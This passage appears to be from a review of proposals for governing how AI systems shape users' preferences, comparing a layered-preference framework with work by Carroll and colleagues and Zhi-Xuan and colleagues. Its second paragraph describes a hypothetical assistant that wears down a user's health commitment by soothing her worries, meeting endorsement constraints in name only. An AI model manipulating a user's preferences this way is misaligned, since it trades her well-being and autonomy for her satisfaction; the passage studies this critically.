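Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so they propose to govern how preferences form. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A system should improve a person's estimated well-being within five constraints. It should limit its influence, avoid creating conflict between the layers, leave the person able to endorse the outcome in retrospect, avoid increasing her factual errors, and keep her options open when its estimate of her preferences is uncertain. The proposal is a theoretical sketch without experiments, and it leaves others to choose the distance measures, tolerances and baseline.

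Some of the constraints are easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. Given her final preferences, she endorses the result. Her appetite also no longer conflicts with her commitment to health, because the assistant wore down that commitment.

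The other constraints might still stop the assistant. If it soothed Alice with false claims about her diet, it would violate the rule on factual errors. If it changed the subject whenever she worried, only the limit on influence might apply, depending on the baseline. That baseline could be how Alice's preferences would develop if the assistant did nothing. But under the same baseline, a smoker's continuing wish to smoke would count as no change, and helping her lose that wish would use up the influence the assistant is allowed.

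Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem, saying that a baseline without intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but not where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They add that a designer needs further value judgments to decide which changes are improvements. Better data on preferences would not supply those judgments. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind their conspiracy example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the system's influence seem desirable. Few people would call it manipulation if the system instead offered Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved.

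Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of good assistance that the people affected negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would let a person's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, but would not manipulate them. They admit it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes, so their proposal still needs a standard, but the people affected would set it rather than whoever picks the baseline. The people affected could also agree to ban particular methods, such as choosing the wording of each offer by what it earns, and an auditor could check for this without estimating anyone's preferences.
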